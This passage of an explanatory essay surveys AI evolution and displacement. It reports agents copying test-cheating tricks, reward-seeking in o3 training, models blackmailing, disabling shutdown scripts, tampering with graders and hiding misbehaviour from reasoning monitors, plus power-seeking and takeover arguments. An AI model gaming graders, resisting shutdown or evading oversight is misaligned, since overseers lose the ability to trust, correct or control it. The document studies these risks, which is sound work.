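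Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every cheater wrote its own code instead of pasting in what it had seen, so the agents were copying the idea of the trick. That makes the trick a meme in Dawkins's sense, and it stayed recognisable although each agent expressed it differently.

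The agents probably copied the cheat for two reasons. One is that they treated the label as permission. Adding a single line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. The other is that the file showed them a method that worked, when every honest attempt had failed. The high rate of copying that remained after the audit supports this, as does a trial in which an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw those cheats cheated anyway. Catching a cheat therefore does limited good if other agents can still read how it was done.

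Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 per cent of the time.

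This spread much faster than a trait that spreads only through bankruptcies and replacements, but it didn't last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't seen one. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39 per cent cheated. The habit seems to have depended mostly on the conversation and faded when it ended. It might last longer in an organisation whose agents keep long memories.

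Selection played little part in this, since agents that cheated left no more descendants than honest agents did. The choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. This result may not extend to other Claude models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

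### Training as a form of selection

Most of what a model does comes from its training, and some of that training closely resembles selection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The competitors are possible behaviours of one model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how the probability of an answer changes in one step of training. Simplified, it is:

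change in p = η × p × f + random noise

Here p is the probability that the model will give a particular answer, η is the learning rate (the size of each step), and f corresponds to fitness. The equation has the same form as the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to describe types that spread in proportion to how common they are and how well they do. A behaviour that the model never tries can't spread, because its p is zero, but a rare one can spread quickly. If each step raises its odds by 10%, a behaviour that appears in one answer in 1,000 will appear in half of all answers after about 73 steps.

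*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning and begins with an artificial model small enough for exact calculation. The reward depended on the quality of the model's actions, and the trait being studied was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked these changes closely.

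One trait that might spread in this way is a tendency to work out what the grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward-hacking, the kind of cheating that Vaid studied. A model hacks its reward when it scores well by doing something its designers didn't intend, such as steering a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game. Unlike the model steering the boat, a reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well, and it may do exactly what its designers intended if it concludes that the grader would catch cheating.

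Reward-seeking is hard to remove through training. Whenever the grader rewards what the designers want, a reward-seeking model and a model that shares the designers' aims will give the same answers and get the same scores, so they have equal fitness and selection can't favor either one. When the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeking model scores higher.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced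 a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Saved version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often, or slightly more often, before it had seen any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't teach it to break its promise. Believing that the grader preferred honesty did change its behaviour. Developers could therefore make the model behave honestly, but its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader and might disappear if it thought nobody was grading.

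Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Behavior changed much less between versions when the documents gave conflicting preferences to two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So training hadn't simply made the model more suggestible. But the strength of the trend varied from test to test. All these versions also came from a single run without safety training, and none of them is the o3 that OpenAI released.

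The result may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with the amount of reinforcement learning and with a model's awareness of its own situation, so Olmo may not have had enough of either. O3's training may also have been unusual, and two models are too few to settle the question.

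Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps. If the developers divide them evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 100 steps in which to spread, but if they divide them among 1,000 kinds, it has only one. A strategy that works on every task, such as finding out what the grader rewards, has all 1,000 steps either way. In the toy model, this reward-seeking strategy can win even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

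A greater variety of tasks would help honest effort too, because sincerely trying to do what the user asked also works on all of them. Whether honest effort or reward-seeking gains more should depend on how common each is at the start and on how often the grader is wrong. Developers who want to prevent reward-seeking therefore have a strong reason to improve their graders, and can't rely on adding more kinds of task.

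### Selection for honesty and cooperation

The same process can spread traits that people want. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about health, law, science and other subjects, rewarding a model for honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Some conversations put the model under pressure or gave it competing incentives. OpenAI reports evidence that such training can make models both safer and more beneficial. Correlated traits may make it easier to select for good character, if rewarding honesty in one setting also brings out honesty in others. But the training is only as reliable as the grader, since a reward-seeking model would also do well on these exercises.

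An older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested whether agents could evolve to be generous to one another. Each agent began a game with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, chose how much to give. The other received twice that amount, so everyone would end up richer if everyone gave generously.

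But only the better-off half of the agents survived to the next generation, so a gift also helped a rival. New agents wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes made indirect reciprocity possible by telling donors about each recipient's reputation. Receiving a gift in the last round gave an agent an unfair advantage, so they ran the game twice in each generation and made every agent a last-round recipient once.

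According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary of the results, over ten generations cooperation grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't grow reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5, and declined among those based on GPT-4o. The rules were the same for all three, so competition alone didn't determine whether the agents became more selfish. These models are long out of date, and their successors may well behave differently.

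Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether selection had caused the changes. Claude may instead have tended to write more generous strategies each time it saw an earlier one, just as prompts drifted towards longer working in Pilgrim's neutral populations. The game also had no human players, so it can't show whether agents that learned to cooperate with one another would cooperate with us.

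### The experiments compared

All of these are breeder scenarios, or cases of imitation and learning that people set up and could stop. None of the studies shows open-ended reproduction in the world, where agents find their own computers and keep copying themselves, and none shows AI systems competing against humans for resources. They do show that the outcome depends on what a system inherits and on who or what does the selecting:

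| Study | What varied | What was passed on | Who or what selected | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Rewritten prompts of profitable agents | Bankruptcy, under rules set by the experimenters | Accuracy rose to 94% or fell to 10%, depending on the market |
| El and Zou | Messages from one model | Changes to the model's parameters | A simulated audience | Messages became more persuasive and usually somewhat more harmful |
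| Ying and colleagues | Bidding strategies | Instructions that each agent rewrote for itself | The agent's own reflection on its bid | Agents won more contracts and deceived in more of their turns |
| Vaid | Honest and cheating code | The idea of a cheat, through shared files | Little selection; agents imitated one another | Cheating spread within a task but mostly faded afterwards |
| Højmark and colleagues | Attempts at training tasks | Changes to the model's parameters | The training grader | Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often |
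| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies for giving | Advice from surviving agents | Survival of the better-off half | Cooperation rose with one model, fell with another and was unreliable with a third |

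## How could goal-directed AIs gain enough knowledge and power to displace people?

An AI system could seek power without any evolution. Whatever outcome it pursues, it will usually do better with more computers, more knowledge and more time in operation. Philosophers call these instrumental goals, because achieving them helps with many other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable goal-directed systems would tend to share such goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012.

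### Goals that serve almost any goal

*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that both men expected such systems to protect and improve themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. A system has a reason to stop its developers from changing its goal, because the altered system wouldn't pursue the current one.

The goal itself can be harmless. A system that only calculated digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited hardware and remove anyone who might switch it off, because more computers mean more digits. (A system told to calculate a million digits and then stop would have much less reason.)

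Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- Many will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request, but weaker evidence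 about what an agent will do when it has tools, a hard task and a grader to satisfy.

### Turner's theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the informal argument into mathematics. They describe an environment as a set of states, with a reward attached to each, and ask how well an agent could do from a given state on average, over many possible reward functions:

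power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward that an agent starting in s can collect, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step.

Power, in the sense of having options, increases the reward an agent can expect. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever, as it would be after a shutdown, gets ½ on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets ⅔ on average, and one with three to choose from gets ¾.

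The theorems rely on a symmetry. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and its reward function ranks shutdown highest. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of the other states produces a new function, under which the agent should avoid shutdown. Every function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that don't. If all of these functions are equally likely, shutdown is best a quarter of the time. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it is best one time in a hundred.

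The theorems don't prove that trained models will seek power, because they are about optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues left extending them to learned behaviour for future work. Developers also don't pick reward functions at random, so "stop when asked" may be common among the goals they train for, even though it is very rare among all possible goals. And an agent can keep its options open without taking away anyone else's, as a robot does when it avoids falling down the stairs.

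Different ways of counting goals and choices give different results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) builds on instrumental convergence but acknowledges an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that found no general bias towards self-preservation. He concluded that "we should not give better than even odds" to an agent choosing what helps it survive.

### What current systems do

Experiments give more direct evidence. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) discusses work by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. In Anthropic's best-known test, from 2025, a model handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the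 affair. In Palisade's test, OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. It did this far less often when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Chin attributes this behaviour to systems pursuing goals with tools and an understanding of their situation, not to a survival instinct. This fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions. But the experimenters designed these situations to provoke trouble, so while the results show that models can behave this way, they give little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary use.

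*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a less contrived case. During a test of abilities at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Thorstad's terms, this is closer to robbing a bank than to asking for a salary. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised models whose written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. When this pressure was strong, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

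None of this amounts to a lasting plan to take control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. That finding is about the systems' abilities rather than their inclinations, and those abilities have been changing fast.

### Instrumental goals and selection

Instrumental reasoning and natural selection can each operate without the other. A single system with no rivals and no copies can't evolve, but it might still conclude that it needs more computers. Selection can spread a trait among systems that don't plan, as it spread short answers among the silent calculators.

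Goal-directed reasoning and selection could be stronger together. An agent that works out that it should acquire extra servers can quickly find a strategy that blind variation might take many generations to find. If the servers help it succeed, and people or programs copy successful agents, then whatever made it reason that way will spread too. Selection also weakens Thorstad's reply. Even if most agents have scruples about power, the few without them could end up with most of the resources, because selection may favour power-seeking.

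People can also select against instrumental reasoning by deleting every agent that resists being switched off. This should work well on agents that plan badly, but an agent that plans well may realise that those that resist are deleted, and cooperate until it no longer has to.

### Seizure of power

The most familiar path to displacement is a takeover. Thorstad sets out a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. Some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity loses control altogether. (Carlsmith adds that this would be a catastrophe, which is a separate judgement.)

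Companies were already building agents as fast as they could in 2026, so most of the dispute is about the later steps. Hendrycks compares our position to that of tigers and gorillas, which are stronger than we are but depend entirely on us for their survival. The comparison leaves out the important fact that gorillas never designed humans, tested them or decided which of them could have children.

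The good behavior of current AI systems may not offer much reassurance about more powerful ones. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A weak agent usually does best by cooperating, but an agent that could take everything would have to compare cooperation with getting almost whatever it wanted, and no one has yet observed an agent in that position.

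Estimates of the danger vary widely. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10 to 25 per cent, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton added that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

### Delegation under competition

In Hendrycks's story, people hand power to AI, so it doesn't need to seize it at the start. At first, a company checks everything its AI systems do. After months without a correction, it stops checking to save money. Once a system has spent a year producing good advertisements from detailed instructions, the company gives it a vaguer instruction, to produce a new campaign based on what worked before. Vague instructions require wide powers, so the company gives its systems bank accounts, control over other AI systems and authority to hire and fire.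 Companies that refuse to grant these powers lose to competitors that grant them, and countries face the same choice. Eventually AI systems run the projects that develop new AI systems, and people lose influence over what the next generation of AI is like.

As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, a sensible company might stop paying people to check its decisions while those checks are still well worth having for everyone else. Suppose a human check costs 50, and each mistake it prevents would cost the company 10,000. If the system makes one mistake in 100 decisions, a check saves the company 100 on average, so the company keeps checking. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, a check saves the company only 10, and the company stops. But if each mistake would also cost other people a million, each check would still save them 1,000 on average.

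A law requiring every company to check would remove the disadvantage of checking, much as safety rules do for airlines. It's harder to see who could enforce such a law on rival armies.

Shareholders who put an AI system in charge of a company haven't yet been displaced, because they can dismiss it as they would a human manager, as long as they can tell that it is doing badly. The danger grows when nobody at the company remembers how to run it, because the owners can then replace one AI manager with another but can't return the job to people.

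### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to all of society and called the process "gradual disempowerment". Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives both a reason to treat people reasonably well. That reason weakens as AI takes over these roles. People could also lose influence over culture if AI systems produce most of what they read and watch. Each change makes the others easier. For example, a company that has replaced its workers with AI can spend its profits on lobbying a government that no longer depends on those workers' taxes.

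David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview that this could happen even if every AI system faithfully did what its operator wanted, because the operators are competing and none of them controls the overall result. He estimated a 70 to 80 per cent chance that humanity would lose much of what it values by 2100.

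*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments get their money from oil rather than their citizens' work, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. The paper exaggerates when it describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, since both governments have shared a good deal of oil money, though most citizens there lack political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a lot, which supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax early.

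Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people have resisted new technologies, fought over them and changed how their societies used them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible. He also argues that people will react to what they expect AI to do before it happens. Some of this reaction may already have begun, since CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explained gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October 2026.

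Jedlička is surely right that the process wouldn't be smooth. But strikes, boycotts and refusals to fight are effective because somebody needs the workers, customers and soldiers. People have a lot of bargaining power if they resist early, but may have very little once AI has replaced them. Conflict could also speed up the process if the side that relied more on AI won.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This is a useful test of whether AI has displaced people or merely become better than them at most things.

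### Comparative advantage

Economists have a well-known reason to think that people could go on earning a living even if machines became better at everything. It is called comparative advantage, and it depends on what each side gives up to make a thing. Here is what a machine and a person can each produce in an hour:

| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 1 |
| Meals | 10 | 1 |

The machine is better than the person at both cooking and writing reports, but it gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if they trade five reports for each meal. The person gets five reports for an hour of cooking instead of writing one, and the machine's owner gives up five reports for a meal instead of ten.

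However, nothing in this argument guarantees that five reports will buy enough to live on. People need food, housing and warmth, which use land and energy that could also run machines. Suppose that the machine uses one unit of energy per hour, and that a person needs 0.04 units' worth of land and energy for each hour of work. The machine can cook a meal for 0.1 units, so nobody will pay a person more than that for cooking one. Now let the machine become ten times as good at both tasks:

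| Per hour of human cooking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The most anyone would pay | 0.1 units | 0.01 units |
| Value of five reports | 0.05 units | 0.005 units |
| What the person needs to live | 0.04 units | 0.04 units |

The cook's comparative advantage hasn't changed, because the machine still gives up 10 reports for each meal it makes. Trade at the old price would still benefit both sides, but the wage no longer covers what the cook needs to live. Better farming could reduce that need, though only up to a point, because a human body uses about 100 watts however cheap its food is.

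Something similar happened to horses in the United States, where the number of horses and mules fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Horses could still do useful work after the tractor arrived, but the work was seldom worth their feed. Unlike horses, people own land and vote. If machines made land more valuable, its human owners would become richer, and governments could tax AI to support everyone else. Trade by itself protects people only if their wages pay for the land and energy they need. If wages fall short, people depend on property and law, which is why losing political influence would matter so much.

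### When competitors coexist

Ecologists have asked a similar question about species. If two species depend on the same scarce resource, the one that can survive on less of it will usually drive out the other. They can coexist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's, typically because they use different resources. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew pairs of single-celled *Paramecium* species together. One species eliminated another that ate the same bacteria, but two species that fed in different parts of the tube survived together.

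AI systems use land and electricity, as people do, but they need advanced chips instead of crops. As long as a chip shortage limits the growth of AI, plenty of land will be left for people. If machines could make chips as easily as they copy software, land and energy might become the limit for both people and AI.

Lo and Zhao model a relationship in which the two sides can also help each other. In each generation, an AI system either helps people, which costs it a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies of itself. Occasionally, with probability p, a failure hits all the systems of one family at once, because they share the same parameters or infrastructure. People then repair some of them. They repair a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they target their help. Systems may also be able to repair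 themselves, and h is this ability divided by people's ability to repair them. If people offer no other rewards, natural selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p) × [(1 − s) + h] / (2s − 1)

A result below zero means no help at all, and a result above one means that every system helps. Helping works as insurance. It costs a family of systems some growth in normal times, but makes repair more likely after a failure. With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives these shares:

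| Accuracy of people's help (s) | Self-repair compared with human repair (h) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 90% | None | 38% |
| 80% | None | 18% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.53 or more | 0% |

Butler thought machines would be kind to us because they needed us. In this model that isn't enough, because selfish systems need people too. Machines must lose something by being unkind and be unable to manage without people. Either condition can fail. Systems may invest in repairing themselves, or become so numerous that people can repair only a few. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, since everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they check.

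AI may also help people too little for them to survive. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people needed a helpful share of at least 32 per cent. If AI can outgrow people unaided and the share stays below what people need, they eventually die out. If AI can't repair itself at all, people don't die out even when the share is low, because a shrinking human population can't maintain the machines, which collapse first.

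Between these cases, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which a larger human population could do more repairs. In 52 per cent of them, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations. In the two runs they show in detail, people won when five early failures held AI back long enough, but not when there was only one early failure.

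People could also punish selfish systems by restricting their reproduction. In an example where the test for selfishness misjudges one system in ten, helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's offspring. If the penalty is smaller, selfish systems still do best despite being punished. If it is larger, systems that merely appear helpful do best, because they never fail the test, whereas helpful systems sometimes do.

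Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the true values. They also assume that selfish AI activity reduces human population growth, which economists might dispute. Their model tracks population size but not who is in charge. Even in its best outcome, where both populations grow without limit, AI could displace humanity by making all the decisions. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) gives more weight to the question of control. In its model, reciprocity strengthens coexistence and governance stabilises it, while a dependence that people can't limit or reverse endangers it.

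### Merger

Humans and AI might also stop competing by merging. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think the two could form a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they combined to form the first complex cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) sketches a future in which humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

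In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) explained how this could begin with society requiring everyone to carry an AI device. Each child's device would receive copies of the algorithms in the parents' devices. Human-device pairs would then differ, pass on their traits together and have different numbers of children, so the pair itself would meet Lewontin's conditions. Selection would favour pairs whose members worked well together. Eventually they would depend on each other so much that nobody would have to enforce the requirement.

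Rainey illustrates this with an experiment in which his colleagues grew red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 of these communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green bacteria, which grow faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mixture, both kinds survived, because this rule kept favouring communities with many of the slower red bacteria. Humans would be the slower partner in a merger with AI, so they would need a similar selection rule to stay in place for a long time.

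In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey later distinguished several ways the relationship between humans and AI could develop. If AI never reproduces but influences which humans have children, it changes human evolution without creating a new individual. A new individual could arise if AI lineages formed lasting partnerships with humans, or if children inherited AI from their parents. As an example of how things can go wrong, Rainey cites a facial cancer of Tasmanian devils that began in one animal's cells and now spreads between animals, evolving in ways that benefit itself and harm its hosts.

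The main difficulty is that selection among human–AI pairs would move at the pace of human generations, so AI could change a great deal before selection had aligned the partners' interests. A merger might not prevent displacement either. Hochberg says that such a transition wouldn't necessarily be threatening, and notes that many earlier ones involved a loss of autonomy. If AI made the decisions for both partners, humans would survive but be displaced, like the mitochondria in Blackmore's comparison.

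### What AI still needed from people in late 2026

In late 2026 AI depended on people for nearly everything physical. People mined the materials for chips, ran the factories that made them, built the data centres and kept the power stations working. Robots helped with much of this, but no group of machines could replace its own worn-out hardware from raw materials. An AI system that seized every data centre in the world would therefore have needed human workers to keep them running.

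AI also depended on law and money. Companies owned the computers, signed the contracts and answered to courts, and governments could order a data centre to close. Most of the money came from human customers and investors, who could take it elsewhere.

This dependence gives people much power, but they don't share it equally. AI depends far more on chip engineers and electricians than on teachers or pensioners, and a government could look after the first group and neglect the second. People would also have to cooperate to use this power. A country that closed its data centres while its rivals kept theirs open would suffer most of the losses itself, and a company that did so might not survive.

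## If AIs outcompete humans, does that show they are better?

Suppose that machines learned to run the mines, chip factories and power stations without us, and that AI systems then displaced humanity. Someone might argue like this:

1. AI systems displaced humans.
2. So AI systems are better than humans.

If AIs outcompete humans, they are probably better at competing, though luck can also decide who wins. Mammals lived alongside the dinosaurs for more than 100 million years and became dominant only after an asteroid struck. But calling AIs "better" is usually meant as praise. It implies that AI systems are more worth having than we are, or that a world run by them would be better. To support that, the argument needs another premise, that whatever displaces something is always, or at least usually, better than what it displaces.

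One could defend such a premise by arguing that fitness is the same thing as goodness, that evolution tends towards progress, or that competition rewards qualities we value for other reasons, such as honesty and intelligence.

### Hume on "is" and "ought"

David Hume noticed the same kind of gap in other people's arguments in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (Book III, 1740). Writers on morality would describe what is and is not the case about God or human affairs, then suddenly start saying what ought and ought not to be. Hume wrote that this change was hard to notice but extremely important. He argued that an "ought" expresses something new, so a writer who introduces one should explain how it follows from statements that don't contain it.

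Philosophers call this the is–ought gap. "Better" falls on the "ought" side because calling one thing better than another is a value judgment. An argument can cross the gap if one of its premises is about values. For example, poisoning a well would kill the villagers, and killing them would be wrong, so poisoning the well would be wrong. The conclusion wouldn't follow without the premise that killing them would be wrong. The argument from displacement has no premise about values, so it doesn't show that AIs are better.

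The philosopher John Searle argued in 1964 that facts alone can sometimes imply what someone ought to do. For example, if Jones promises to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. But if Searle was right, it's because making a promise means taking on an obligation. Being better isn't part of what it means to win a contest for resources.

### Spencer and the "survival of the fittest"

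The phrase "survival of the fittest" makes the missing premise easy to overlook. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer introduced it in 1864 as another name for natural selection, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought "selection" made readers imagine an intelligent chooser, so he crossed out "natural selection" in his own copy of *On the Origin of Species* and pencilled in Spencer's phrase. The new phrase avoided that misunderstanding, but the theologian James Martineau soon misread it as the survival of the better.

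Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", wrote in *Mr. Martineau on Evolution* (1872) that he had chosen the word "fittest" because the survivors often aren't better or stronger in any ordinary sense. He thought that evolution very often favours what we would call inferiority. Size, strength and intelligence reduce an animal's fertility, so if its way of life doesn't require them, its descendants may do better by losing them and having more young. Tapeworms, for instance, have no mouth or gut, because they live in food that their host has digested. Spencer believed that there were more species of parasite than of all other animals combined.

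Spencer did base an ethics on evolution, however. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that conduct evolves as bodies do, and that its last stages appear when people live close together in large numbers. Conduct then gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more industrial, and as people stop injuring one another and start to help. This doesn't defend ruthlessness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* warns against reading him through admirers such as the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who used his theory to justify merciless economic competition. But their reading has some basis in his writing. New Learning Online's *Herbert Spencer on the Survival of the Fittest* reproduces a passage in which he objects to laws that provide for people in illness and old age or educate their children.

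### Huxley's lichens

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, thought that Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" had done a lot of damage. In an 1890 letter reproduced in *Huxley bites Spencer* (Carr, 2020), he complained that many people take "fittest" to mean "best" or "highest". *Jungle versus Garden* quotes his remark that selection may work towards degradation, as it has in some parasites.

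Three years later, Huxley made the point in a public lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, by asking his audience to imagine the northern hemisphere growing cold again. The fittest plants might then be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If the hemisphere grew hotter instead, only the creatures of a tropical jungle might survive in the Thames valley. In each case the survivors would be the fittest only because they suited the new climate.

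Huxley also disputed the idea that evolution could tell us how to live. He thought our moral feelings had probably evolved, but so had our immoral ones, and "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing that both evolved gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. He concluded that a society makes ethical progress by combating the struggle for existence, and that virtue requires conduct opposed "in all respects" to what wins that struggle.

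This last claim goes too far. Huxley admitted in a note to the lecture that social life is itself a product of evolution, and that even animal societies restrain their members. The American philosopher John Dewey developed the objection in an 1898 reply, also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that people must adapt to conditions that include other people, with their laws, habits and ideals, so a thief may be quite badly adapted to a decent society.

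Dewey's point is a good one, and it applies well to AI because people help decide which systems spread through the laws they write and the products they buy. But it doesn't show that fitness measures goodness. In Dewey's decent society, honest people do well because others already value honesty and have set up society to reward it. The same people would do badly in a society of thieves, even though they would be just as good.

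### Moore and the naturalistic fallacy

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known criticism of evolutionary ethics. In "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) wrote that the survival of the fittest means "merely the survival of the fittest to survive". The theory of natural selection explains why some forms of life survived, but doesn't show whether this was good or bad. It would explain equally well why a species that we thought "infinitely lower" had replaced us.

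Moore complained that Spencer had left out a step. Spencer argued at length that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, then claimed to have shown that the more evolved kinds have more ethical sanction. Moore agreed that more evolved conduct might be better, but said this needs a separate argument.

Moore also admitted that Spencer's position was hard to pin down. Elsewhere in the same book, Spencer says that evolved conduct is better only if life contains more pleasure than pain, which makes pleasure the real standard. Moore replied that even by this standard, more life is not necessarily better. Suppose that 1,000 beings enjoy 10 units of pleasure each and could be replaced by 5,000 beings who enjoy one unit each. There would be five times as much life but only half as much pleasure. Someone who cares only about pleasure should therefore prefer the smaller population, even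 if the larger one would outcompete it.

Moore thought that evolutionary ethics often rests on what he called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of identifying goodness with some natural property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved. His main argument is that a person can know that something has any given natural property, such as leaving many descendants, and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "leaves many descendants", that question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is married.

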